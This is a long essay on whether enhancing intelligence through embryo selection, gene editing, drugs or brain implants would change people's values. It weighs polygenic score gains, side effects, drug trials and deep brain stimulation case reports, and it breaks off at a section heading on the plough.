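Nucleus Genomics ranks up to 20 embryos for about $6,000 on top of the cost of IVF (Komando, 2026, *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find...*). In September 2026, the company presented a new set of models called Vitruvian. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced that the models could optimise an embryo's DNA by up to 14 IQ points (InfoVaticana, 2026, *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel*).

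Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) explains that Nucleus's technical document gives 14.3 points as the expected difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents could easily mistake this for the gain their child would get. The expected advantage over an average embryo is 7.2 points, which is the figure that matters to a couple because without the test they would pick more or less at random.

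The formula gives almost the same numbers. Nucleus reports that its model explains about 19 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability among siblings, so r is about 0.44. With ten embryos, the best should be about 7.1 points above average, and the gap between best and worst should be twice that. The 14.3 points are therefore a prediction from the score's accuracy, and nobody has measured such a difference in selected children. Nucleus launched its embryo service in June 2025, so its customers' first children are still babies. Early school tests may understate any benefit, because researchers at the Wellcome Sanger Institute and elsewhere have found that common variants affect cognitive performance more as children grow older.

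Lior Pachter, a computational biologist, objects that the company's estimates assume people choose partners without regard to intelligence. When similar people have children together, genetic differences between families grow while the variation within each family stays about the same, so a couple's embryos have less than half of the population's variance. If partners' scores correlated at 0.2, for example, the gain would be about a tenth smaller. Komando mentions an outside analysis that puts the advantage over an average embryo closer to five points.

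In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It concluded that the company hadn't shown it could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. Selection could still produce a real average gain of several points, since a score that picks the better of two embryos 64 per cent of the time will raise the average result even though it is often wrong. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine objects more broadly, regarding selection for traits such as intelligence and height as outside the scope of reproductive medicine, Radar Digital reports.

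Herasight, a competitor, published a study of its own score, *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, in April 2026. The study included 4,642 pairs of siblings from the UK Biobank, a large British health database. A sibling whose score was one SD higher than the other's did about 0.36 SD better on a reasoning test, on average. The test has thirteen questions and lasts two minutes, so people who take it twice often get rather different results. This noise weakens the measured relationship between the score and ability. After correcting for it and adding a smaller American sample, the company estimated the effect at about 0.45 SD.

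With that estimate, the gain from ten embryos would be 7.3 points, compared with 5.8 before the correction. The correction is standard, and parents presumably care more about their child's ability than about a score on one short test, but the correction accounts for a fifth of the predicted gain. Herasight claimed gains of 6 to 9 points at its launch, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The formula gives that range for about 6 to 20 embryos.

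Herasight kept the exact method for building its score secret for commercial reasons. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless it included the details. The editors published it anyway, but acknowledged that outsiders can't verify how much variance the score predicts. The company also tested a second score made from public data, which likewise kept most of its predictive power between siblings. Since two companies have reached similar figures from overlapping data, a gain of about seven IQ points from selecting among ten embryos is plausible as an upper estimate for people of European ancestry.

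The gain would be smaller for people without European ancestry. In Herasight's American sample, the score's effect was about a third smaller among African Americans than among European Americans. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* criticizes the field because most of its research covers people with Western European ancestry. *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026) calls the industry dangerously underregulated.

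Predictions have improved considerably in ten years. Gwern's *Embryo selection* calculated that using the best score of 2016 to choose among ten embryos would add about three IQ points. A later simulation by Shai Carmi and colleagues, described in Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, also gave three. Gwern estimated that a score capturing everything common variants could predict about IQ, as existing tests measured it, would add at most about nine points. Much of the possible improvement from better scores has therefore already happened.

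### Larger gains

Making more embryos would help only a little. With a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance, a couple with 100 embryos could expect to gain about 9 IQ points, and a couple with a million about 18. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight still considers laboratory-made eggs a priority, because most couples now have only a few embryos to choose from.

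Repeated selection would achieve far more. A laboratory would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos and select again, without waiting for the embryos to grow into adults. It would have to mix cells from many families, or the embryos would become inbred and the variation would run out. Each round of choosing the best of ten would add about 1.09 SDs to the score, so nine or ten rounds would add about ten SDs. tsvibt expects an increase of that size to raise IQ by about 50 points. If the score predicted IQ only 80 per cent as well between siblings, the gain would be closer to 40 points.

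Biologists have bred healthy mice from laboratory-made eggs, but human eggs are harder to make. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and fertilised them. Most of the embryos stopped developing early, and the rest had abnormal chromosomes. Repeated selection would need a reliable version of this process for both eggs and sperm. Errors could also build up unnoticed over ten rounds in a dish, because no child would be born along the way.

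Gene editing requires knowing which variants affect IQ, but embryo selection does not. Neighbouring stretches of DNA usually pass from parent to child together, so a score can predict IQ using a variant that has no effect itself but sits beside one that does. Someone who selects an embryo gets both variants, but editing only the first would not change IQ. In *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, Gusev points out that researchers have tested few of the associated variants experimentally.

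Each variant also has a tiny effect. If the average edit added 0.2 points, a gain of 30 points would take 150 correct edits in one embryo, with very little accidental damage elsewhere in the genome. Anomaly thinks editing at many sites at once may be "quite a few years away".

Larger studies are finding more genetic variants that could be edited. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* describes an analysis of more than 430,000 people, many of whom had never taken the intelligence test. The researchers estimated the missing scores from dozens of other facts about each person, and the number of associated common variants rose from 385 to 608. When they checked an early version of the method within families, the estimated genetic influence fell by about half, probably because the estimated scores had absorbed differences in social background.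 An editor who relied on that version might have changed variants linked more to being born into a comfortable family than to intelligence. The researchers later revised the method.

The same study linked rare damaging variants in 26 genes to lower scores. Repairing such variants is a more promising use of editing, because the damage plausibly explains the lower scores. But most people carry few of them, so repairs alone would probably not produce a population of geniuses.

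Even perfect editing might not produce the predicted IQ. Adding up the effects of separate variants works well in the ordinary range, but no one alive has a score ten SDs above average, so nobody has checked whether it still works there. If, for example, many of the variants help by making certain brain cells slightly easier to excite, a few more might improve learning, while hundreds more might cause seizures.

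Selection in farm animals can change a trait a great deal, and other traits may change with it. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014), in *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005*, raised three strains of chicken on the same diet. At eight weeks the 1957 strain weighed 0.9 kg and the 2005 strain 4.2 kg, so selection had kept increasing growth for about half a century. But fast-growing chickens are prone to leg and heart problems. Breeders also got more meat partly by increasing the birds' motivation to eat, and the birds are now so hungry that farmers have to ration the food of breeding birds to keep them healthy and fertile.

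### Calculating a side effect

To predict a side effect, a geneticist needs the slope of the second trait on the intelligence score. This is the average difference in the trait between siblings whose scores differ by one SD. If the relationship is a straight line:

shift in the trait = rise in the score × within-family slope

The slope has to come from comparisons within families. If children with high scores are calmer only because they grow up in calmer homes, choosing a different embryo for the same home won't produce a calmer child.

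Selecting the best of ten embryos raises the score by 1.09 SDs. If each SD increase in the score raised aggression by 0.1 SD, an illustrative figure, this selection would raise aggression by about 0.11 SD, which is too little to notice in a single child. Raising the score by ten SDs would raise aggression by a full SD if the relationship stayed linear.

Small shifts in an average have larger effects at the extremes. On a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of people are more than two SDs above the mean. Raising the mean by 0.11 SD would put about 2.9 per cent of people above that original line, and raising it by one SD would put about 16 per cent above it. If people above that line were dangerous, ten-SD enhancement would make them seven times as common among the enhanced.

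The effect on a whole country would be much weaker at first. Komando notes that about 2% of American babies come from IVF. If all their parents chose the best of ten embryos, average aggression across the whole generation would rise by only about 0.002 SD. The change would matter more if it were concentrated among future leaders, and D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, observes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't buy.

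### Political beliefs

*Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring such a slope for something like values. The study covered more than 300 families in Minnesota, including 293 biological children and 326 adopted children, most of whom had come from South Korea as babies or toddlers. The children took IQ tests at about 15 and answered political questions at about 32, including whether obedience and respect for authority were the most important virtues for children to learn and whether marijuana should be legal.

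The researchers first compared siblings. A sibling whose IQ was one SD higher scored 0.35 SD lower on authoritarianism and 0.28 SD higher on social liberalism. Parents' politics can't explain these differences, because siblings share their parents. But an experience that only one sibling had, such as being taught by an inspiring teacher, might have affected both that sibling's test results and opinions.

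Polygenic scores help with this problem, because a teacher can't change a child's DNA. The researchers used separate scores for cognitive performance and education. They controlled for the parents' scores when studying biological children, and relied on adoption agencies having placed adopted children more or less at random. Higher scores again predicted more social liberalism and less authoritarianism. An education score one SD higher predicted views 0.19 SD further to the left on a combined political scale.

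Supplementary results from Edwards and colleagues give a corresponding slope of 0.18 for the cognitive score. Selecting the best of ten embryos on that score would therefore move the average child about 0.2 SD to the left politically, though the true shift could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.4 SD. Extending the line to ten SDs would put the average enhanced person further left than about 96 per cent of people today. That extrapolation is hard to believe, because it predicts the politics of such people from data on a few hundred Minnesotans.

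The sample is small for this kind of work, and the researchers calculated that one of their main genetic tests had only a 40 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected. With so little power, estimates that reach statistical significance tend to be exaggerated by chance. A larger twin study in Sweden by Rafael Ahlskog offers some reassurance, since it found that an education score predicted social liberalism within families, with a slope of 0.14.

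It is also unclear how the genes influence opinion. Intelligent people may know more facts, stay longer at university or choose friends with different views. The variants might also affect politics through personality, without involving intelligence. When the researchers controlled for education and income, the slope for the cognitive score fell from 0.18 to about 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. Part of the effect might come through schooling, but the sample is too small to tell.

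A more intelligent person may therefore reach different political conclusions without caring about different things. The findings on economic policy suggest that these conclusions also depend on time and place. In earlier studies, more intelligent people were very slightly more likely to hold conservative economic views, whereas the Minnesotans with higher IQs leaned left. Edwards and colleagues suggest that American politics may have changed in the 2010s, when educated voters moved to left-wing parties over social issues and perhaps adopted those parties' economic views. If so, the genes influenced opinions about taxes only by making people more likely to join a group that already held them.

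This is roughly what Millidge would expect if culture supplies most values. It also makes values harder to predict, because the same embryo might grow up to hold different views in Minnesota in 2020 and in Shanghai in 2050. The result on authoritarianism is mildly encouraging for someone who fears that enhanced people would be natural tyrants. However, the scale measures willingness to obey and enforce authority, and a person could score low on it while wanting a lot of power for herself.

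### Personality, antisocial behaviour and mental illness

Genetic correlations cover many more traits, though most come from studies of unrelated people. They range from −1 to +1, where zero means that variants that raise one trait have no consistent effect on the other.

*Uncovering the genetic architecture of broad antisocial behavior* (Tielbeek et al., 2022) combined data on about 85,000 people and found a genetic correlation of about −0.4 between antisocial behaviour and intelligence, and a similar one between antisocial behaviour and years of schooling. Variants that raise intelligence therefore tend to be associated with less fighting, rule-breaking and crime.

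Selection is expected to reduce antisocial behaviour only slightly, despite the genetic correlation of −0.4. For each SD increase in the score used for selection, the reduction in SDs can be no larger than the genetic correlation multiplied by the square root of the share of variance in antisocial behaviour that common variants explain. That share is about 8 per cent, so the limit is about 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.11 SD. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would therefore reduce antisocial behaviour by about 0.12 SD at most. Similarly, Herasight found that disruptive behaviour among American nine- and ten-year-olds was about 0.10 SD lower for each additional SD on the company's score. It compared children from different families, so home life may explain part of the difference.

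This evidence counts against the fear that selecting for intelligence would produce more sociopaths, at least for small gains. It is weaker for people who do harm legally or unnoticed. Surveys and court records are a good way to identify teenagers who start fights, but may miss an executive who ruins rivals through patient deceit. More intelligent people might also be better at hiding the harm they do.

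*Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals* (Savage et al., 2018) found negative genetic correlations between intelligence and both attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (about −0.4) and schizophrenia (about −0.2), but a positive correlation with autism (about 0.2). The researchers who studied 430,000 people give the link with autism as one reason not to use their results for choosing embryos. Herasight, however, found slightly fewer autistic symptoms among children with higher scores. Both findings may be right, since a questionnaire about ordinary children doesn't measure the same thing as a diagnosis.

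A score for education would have different side effects from a score for intelligence. People stay in school for many reasons besides ability, including curiosity, patience and a wish to please. In *Investigating the genetic architecture of noncognitive skills using GWAS-by-subtraction*, Demange and colleagues (2021) isolated the genetic influences on education that don't work through cognitive performance. These influences were associated with greater openness to experience and less risk-taking, but also with a higher risk of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and anorexia. Parents who chose an embryo for its education score, believing it measured intelligence, would be selecting partly for these other traits.

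Selecting for intelligence would probably change personality only slightly. Intelligence has a positive genetic correlation with openness, and Herasight found that siblings with higher scores were less neurotic, by about 0.05 SD for each SD of the score. They were also somewhat more satisfied with their friendships, but they were no happier in general and no more satisfied with their work.

### Mice with better memory

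Animal experiments can show the effects of deliberately changing a gene. The best-known case involves the NMDA receptor, a protein that helps brain cells strengthen their connections when they are active at the same time. Young animals have more receptors containing a part called NR2B than adults do. These receptors stay open longer, which makes it easier to strengthen connections. In *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice* (1999), Tang and colleagues gave mice extra copies of the NR2B gene that were active in the forebrain.

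The altered mice remembered objects for longer than normal mice did and learned the position of a hidden platform in a pool of water faster. They also learned more quickly to fear a place where they had received a shock. When the shocks stopped, they lost their fear faster, seemingly because they were also better at learning that the place had become safe.

Two years later, Wei and colleagues (2001), in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*, tested how similar mice reacted to pain. The mice responded normally to brief pain from sources such as heat. But after injections that caused inflammation, they showed stronger and more persistent signs of pain than ordinary mice. The extra receptors were active both in forebrain regions that store memories and in two that process pain.

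Tang and two colleagues replied that the mice might react more strongly to an injured paw because they learn better from pain, not because they feel more of it. The experiments don't settle this, because researchers can only infer pain from behaviour such as licking or pulling away. Under either explanation, the change that improved memory also altered how the mice responded to a bad experience. A person with the same change might become more cautious after an injury, or more preoccupied with it, without having intended to.

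The experiment changed one gene with a large effect, so it is a poor model for embryo selection, which acts on hundreds of variants with tiny effects. It is more relevant to a drug or an edit that strongly altered one part of the brain's learning system. Human genetic studies could miss such a change, because few or no people carry anything like it.

### From correlation to deliberate change

A genetic correlation can arise even when no gene affects both traits. If intelligent people tend to marry tall people, their children will inherit variants for both, and height and intelligence will correlate across the population. In that case, editing the variants for intelligence would leave height unchanged. Lee and Morris explain that comparisons within families remove this problem, since a child who receives one parent's variant for intelligence is no more likely to receive an unrelated variant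 for height. Most published genetic correlations between intelligence and personality or mental illness haven't been confirmed this way.

A correlation is also an average over many variants, and individual variants can have different effects. Lee and Morris describe a study that identified 24 places in the genome where variants affect brain volume. At all 24, the variant for a larger brain also went with higher IQ. Researchers who started from 243 places that affect IQ found that the variant for higher IQ went with a larger brain at only 151 of them, or 62 per cent. Intelligence can apparently increase in several ways, some of which have little to do with brain size. Two engineers could therefore raise IQ by the same amount using different variants and get different side effects, even if the average correlation were zero.

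Parents or clinics could use this variety to avoid side effects they knew about. Suppose the intelligence score correlates at 0.3 with a score for anorexia among a couple's embryos. The clinic could rank the embryos by the part of the intelligence score that is unrelated to the anorexia score. The expected gain would be multiplied by √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95, so a gain of 5.7 points would become 5.4. The loss is small, but the method works only for traits that have a good score of their own. No such score exists for most of what people mean by values, such as loyalty to friends or concern for strangers.

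Existing studies also describe people who weren't selected as embryos, such as the Minnesota siblings, who grew up without anyone knowing their polygenic scores. Parents who have paid thousands of dollars for the embryo with the highest predicted IQ may push the child harder at school or be disappointed by ordinary marks. Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that screening companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. A child who grows up under that pressure may learn to care more about winning, whichever genetic variants she carries.

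## Drugs and brain implants: trials and case reports

The human genetic studies compare people born with different variants. Drug trials and brain implants are a more direct test, because doctors alter an adult's brain and can see whether the person's choices change. In a placebo-controlled trial, chance decides who takes the real drug, so family background can't explain a consistent difference between the groups. However, hardly any of these treatments make a healthy person much more capable, so they can show whether altering the brain changes people's motives, but not whether a large gain in intelligence would.

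### Serotonin and the price of a shock

In the best-known trials, the psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues gave people citalopram, a common antidepressant. Brain cells release serotonin to signal to one another and then reabsorb it. Citalopram blocks the reabsorption, so the serotonin acts for longer. The team's 2010 study had 24 healthy volunteers, according to NEJM Clinician. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) explains that each volunteer took citalopram, a placebo and atomoxetine, which acts on a different brain chemical, without knowing which was which.

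The volunteers judged moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save five workers. On citalopram they were less willing to approve of such direct harm, but their views on less personal harms, such as diverting the trolley towards a single worker, did not shift in the same way. Almost all of the effect came from the more empathetic participants, a group of only about a dozen.

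They also played a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing. On citalopram they refused unfair offers less often, although they judged the offers to be just as unfair.

It is debatable whether either change is an improvement. Someone who stops refusing unfair offers is gentler towards greedy people, but does less to discourage greed. *Normal Human Variation* also warns against reading too much into answers to hypothetical dilemmas on which people often disagree anyway. Such answers are weak evidence, for example, that a passenger on citalopram would hesitate to tackle a hijacker.

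*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) reports two placebo-controlled trials, one of citalopram in 89 people and one of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, in 86 people. The experimenters first adjusted an electric shock to the wrist until each participant found it mildly painful. Participants then made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer. The chooser always received the money, but the shocks were sometimes for an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the experimenters carried it out.

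The researchers summarised each person's choices with a number, κ (kappa), that measures aversion to causing harm. Leaving out an adjustment for the extra weight people give to losses, the value of accepting an offer is:

value = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a penny. The lowest price at which a person will accept one more shock is κ/(1 − κ), found by setting the value to zero. With money counted in pounds, a κ of 0.31 gives a price of about 44p.

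That was the average price for shocking a stranger in the placebo group, compared with 35p for shocking oneself. Citalopram raised the prices to 73p for a stranger and 60p for oneself. The difference in κ for strangers' pain was about half a standard deviation, and people on citalopram chose 35 fewer shocks for strangers over the session. They felt pain at the same level as the placebo group, and small differences in mood did not explain the result.

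People on the placebo wanted about 26 per cent more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves, and people on citalopram wanted about 22 per cent more. The drug therefore barely changed how they weighed other people's pain against their own, but it made them care more about pain, or less about money, regardless of who would be hurt.

Hobbs, Murphy and colleagues (2020) tested citalopram again with a different task in *Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition*. In a preregistered trial, they randomly assigned 41 healthy volunteers to the drug or a placebo. In a game where each player can cooperate or betray the other, the citalopram group cooperated 20 percentage points more often (margin of error 2 to 37 points). This fits the earlier findings but doesn't replicate the shock experiment. People also cooperate more when they expect their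 partner to, so the drug may have changed what participants expected of the other player without changing how much they cared about that player.

### Dopamine, sedatives and stimulants

Levodopa affected how people weighed a stranger's pain against their own. Participants on placebo wanted more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves. Those on levodopa did not clearly do so, and they chose about ten more shocks for the stranger over the session than the placebo group did. The evidence is weaker than for citalopram, because the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04) and a direct comparison of the two drugs found no significant difference in this effect.

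By contrast, *Dopamine Boosts Motivation for Prosocial Effort in Parkinson's Disease* (Talbot, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) found that medication narrowed the gap between how hard patients worked for themselves and for a stranger. The study tested 37 people with Parkinson's disease, which destroys the cells that make dopamine, once after they took their usual medication and once after they skipped it. They could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle hard for up to ten, and on half the trials the credits went to a stranger. In both sessions, they worked harder for themselves than for the stranger.

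The tasks differ, since refusing to hurt someone is not the same as making an effort for them. The participants also started with different dopamine levels. The medication brought the patients' low dopamine closer to normal, whereas levodopa pushed healthy people above their usual level. *Baseline impulsivity may moderate L-DOPA effects on value-based decision-making* describes a trial in 87 healthy adults that fits the idea that the starting level matters. Levodopa had no overall effect on impulsive choice, but it made the more impulsive participants less inclined to gamble for gains. The researchers suggest that both very low and very high dopamine make people impulsive.

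Other drugs that act on dopamine can change whom people favour. *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine* describes a trial in which healthy women on pramipexole, a Parkinson's drug, shared less money with people close to them and more with people they hardly knew. A utilitarian might welcome that change even if the women's families did not.

Results for sedatives are inconsistent. An earlier study found that lorazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, made people more willing to endorse harmful actions in moral dilemmas. Martinez, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments*, found no such shift in 81 healthy volunteers, who rated acts of helping and harming and answered questions about injustice. They used a low dose and different tests, so the earlier result may still be right. Volunteers who scored high on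 the placebo tended to score lower on lorazepam, but this would happen even if the drug did nothing. Unusually high scores on an unreliable test tend to fall when people are tested again.

*Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement* describes a trial in which 40 volunteers took either a placebo or propranolol, a heart drug that dampens the body's stress response. Those who took propranolol were less accepting of harmful actions than those who took the placebo. It therefore seems that a calming drug can push moral judgement in either direction. *Modulation of Social Cognition via Hallucinogens and "Entactogens"* reports that neither psilocybin nor a moderate dose of MDMA (ecstasy) changed people's answers to moral dilemmas. In one study, MDMA made people more generous to a friend but not to a stranger.

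Stimulants are the drugs that healthy people most often take to improve their performance, and the gains are small. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled many trials and found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved scores on mental tests by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations and modafinil by about 0.1. They found no overall benefit from dextroamphetamine. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave these drugs to 40 people and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack. On the drugs, participants worked longer and tried more combinations but found worse solutions.

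Bowman's participants were apparently more motivated to keep working, but the experiment did not test whether they cared any differently about other people. Most stimulant trials in healthy people measure attention, memory and problem-solving, so they would miss such a change. *Cultivating conscience*, which discusses treatments for antisocial young people, cites work suggesting that better impulse control makes patients with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder less likely to harm others. These patients may be acting on values they already had.

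### A year on an antidepressant

Most of these trials tested one dose on a single day, whereas an enhancement would have to last. In one longer study, 66 healthy volunteers took either escitalopram, a close relative of citalopram, or a placebo for at least three weeks. *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* reports that the drug made people's choices less responsive to rewards and penalties. If that carried over into daily life, it could gradually affect what people learned to pursue.

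The largest test of whether a serotonin drug changes behaviour outside the laboratory took place in Australia. *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)* (Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 630 impulsive men with at least two violent convictions to a year of either a placebo or sertraline, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin. Over the year, the courts convicted 22.6 per cent of the sertraline group and 22.5 per cent of the placebo group of a new violent offence.

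The trial does not rule out a moderate effect, since the true result could be anything from a quarter fewer offenders to a third more. Only 204 men were still taking part after a year. After two years, 28.2 per cent of the sertraline group had committed a domestic violence offence, compared with 35.7 per cent of the placebo group. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least that large would arise about 4 per cent of the time. The researchers added the two-year comparison after the trial, and it was one of several, so the result needs further study before it is treated as a finding.

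Regular contact with the clinical team may have helped more than the drug. All the men had weekly phone calls, monthly visits from nurses and a crisis line. Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation*, compared men in the placebo group with men who had left before the randomised stage. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that the placebo group committed 0.37 fewer domestic violence offences per man over a year. The men who left had longer criminal records, averaging about 14 previous offences compared with 11 in the placebo group, and the adjustment may not have accounted for every difference.

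The results of the shock experiment and the Australian trial are compatible, because a drug can make people demand an extra 29p before shocking a stranger and still have little effect on a man who is drunk and furious. Showing that a drug could protect the values of enhanced people would require evidence like the Australian trial's, and so far that evidence is discouraging.

### How deep brain stimulation works

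Deep brain stimulation is a treatment for Parkinson's disease and some other disorders, including severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Surgeons pass thin electrodes through the skull into a small structure deep in the brain and connect them by a wire under the skin to a battery-powered stimulator, implanted below the collarbone or in the wall of the abdomen. The stimulator sends electrical pulses that alter the target's abnormal activity, as UZ Gent explains in its hospital brochure *Diepe hersenstimulatie voor patiënten met de ziekte van Parkinson* (2021). Doctors use a remote control to adjust the frequency, strength and length of the pulses, or to switch them off.

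Brain implants for Parkinson's disease usually target the subthalamic nucleus. Part of it helps control movement, but other parts belong to circuits for emotion and motivation. The implant's pulses can spread from one part to another, so a setting that stops a patient's tremor may also change her mood.

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who became manic three years after receiving a brain implant for Parkinson's disease. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No setting in between gave him both a clear mind and reasonable movement.

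The doctors decided that he was competent to choose when the stimulation was off. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but barely able to move, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to get around and look after himself. He chose the ward, and the doctors had him legally committed there.

His case is not a clear example of value drift, since he agreed to the change while his mind was clear. He may have wanted only to move and accepted the mania as a side effect. But he could not revise the decision in the usual way, because the stimulation that let him walk also left him incompetent to reconsider it.

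Patients do not always notice when a brain implant changes their mood. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two people with Parkinson's disease who moved much better after surgery and reported no side effects. Their families told the doctors that both had become hypomanic, a milder form of mania. The doctors would have missed this if they had relied only on questionnaires filled in by the patients. Changing the stimulation settings ended the hypomania.

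Patients and carers also report less dramatic changes. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few describe someone becoming more selfish, impulsive, emotional or withdrawn after treatment. Some of these changes faded within months, while others lasted. Some were exaggerations of traits that had already appeared during the illness.

### The dispute over personality change

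Cases like these have prompted a large philosophical literature on whether stimulation turns patients into different people. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles and concluded that this literature had grown much faster than the evidence. They found that few studies had asked patients directly and that many papers relied on the same handful of cases. They still considered the changes patients reported to be a serious ethical concern.

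*Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* likewise calls the ethical worries about personality "largely speculative". Case reports can show that something is possible but not how often it happens, because doctors are more likely to write up a startling case than an ordinary one.

Parkinson's disease also changes people without any operation. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, a reply to Gilbert and his co-authors, lists depression, anxiety, apathy, hallucinations and delusions among the disease's symptoms, some of which come from the drugs used to treat it. The Dutch psychiatrist later explained, in Leentjens, Horstkötter and De Wert's *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017), that the range of tolerable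 settings in his patient's case had narrowed as the disease progressed, which means the stimulator was only part of the cause.

A randomised trial can separate the effects of treatment from those of the disease. Mednet's *DBS bij patiënten met Parkinson en gedragsproblemen* summarises one such trial, EARLYSTIM, which compared deep brain stimulation plus medication with medication alone in patients with Parkinson's disease. Stimulation reduced the behavioural side effects of the drugs. The patients knew which treatment they were getting, which may have influenced the results, but the trial is good evidence that stimulation does not usually make behaviour worse.

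Studies of personality in deep brain stimulation patients have produced conflicting results. *Deep Brain Stimulation: In Search of Reliable Instruments*, a survey of the available tests, cites one study in which personality traits improved in 35 per cent of patients and worsened in another 35 per cent. A later study by the same researchers found no change. If a third of patients become kinder and a third become crueller, the group's average score may stay the same and hide both changes. *Deep Brain Stimulation: Psychological and Neuroethical Perspectives*, a review from October 2025, notes that scholars still do not agree on a definition of personality, which makes it harder to say what the tests should measure.

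The sceptics are right that nobody knows how often stimulation changes what patients care about, but the shortage of good studies doesn't justify confidence that such changes are rare. The case reports show that altering one small region of an adult's brain can sometimes change what she wants, even when the doctors were only trying to help her move.

### Brain-computer interfaces

Most brain-computer interfaces record brain signals without stimulating the brain. For example, a paralysed person imagines moving a hand, and software translates the brain activity into cursor movement. Such a device cannot directly alter its user's motives, although it could change how she thinks of herself.

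In 2019, Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tested an implant in Australia that monitored their brain activity and warned them when a seizure was likely. One woman became so confident with it that she saw it as part of herself. When the company behind the trial ran out of money, surgeons removed her implant, and she felt that she had lost part of who she was. Another participant disliked the constant reminders of being ill. Both participants had the same implant, so a designer could not have predicted either reaction from its technical specifications.

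Six people are too few to estimate how common either response is. Trials of newer implants have mostly measured safety and how quickly users can type, speak or move a cursor, so they could miss a gradual change in users' priorities. Adding interviews with users and their families would cost little compared with the surgery.

### From patients to healthy people

Patients are an imperfect guide to how the same treatments would affect healthy people, because a change that would worry a healthy person may be what a patient wants. People with OCD can spend hours a day on rituals they consider pointless, and if stimulation frees them from these, they may act more in line with their own values. *Becoming more oneself?*, based on the experiences of 18 people treated for OCD, discusses how hard it is to judge a change in a personality that a psychiatric disorder has helped to shape. Leentjens and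 colleagues think the important question is whether patients find the change disruptive or liberating. That is a reasonable test for someone escaping an illness, but it would have missed the hypomania of the two patients who didn't notice their own symptoms.

Patients also have more to gain than healthy people do. A man who can't get out of bed may reasonably accept a risk of mania that a healthy programmer hoping to concentrate better should refuse. The same drug can have different effects on people with low and normal dopamine, so a treatment that makes patients more generous may not do so for anyone else.

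Being able to reverse a treatment is a safeguard. The Dutch doctors could turn the man's stimulation down before asking him what he wanted. A cautious adult could try a reversible enhancement for a month, stop, and decide without its influence whether to resume. This isn't possible for a person whose genome was edited before birth.

However, this safeguard works only if the person or her relatives notice that something is wrong. She also needs control over the device, and patients with deep brain stimulators depend largely on their doctors to change the settings, whereas people on medication can stop taking their pills. The effects may also outlast the treatment. *Persistence of mania after cessation of stimulation following subthalamic deep brain stimulation* describes a patient whose mania continued after doctors turned the stimulator off. Even when the brain does return to normal, the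 person may be left with debts or a broken marriage.

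## Tools that change what their users value

Some of the most widely used tools change what their users value, even though they don't act directly on the brain as drugs and implants do. People usually assume that a tool such as a plough or a television lets its owner do more without changing her aims. Its effect on values is hard to test because people choose their tools, and families who buy a television may already differ from families who don't. The best historical evidence comes from natural experiments, in which access to a tool depended on soil, politics or the pace of construction and had little to do with people's values.

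### The plough and women's work

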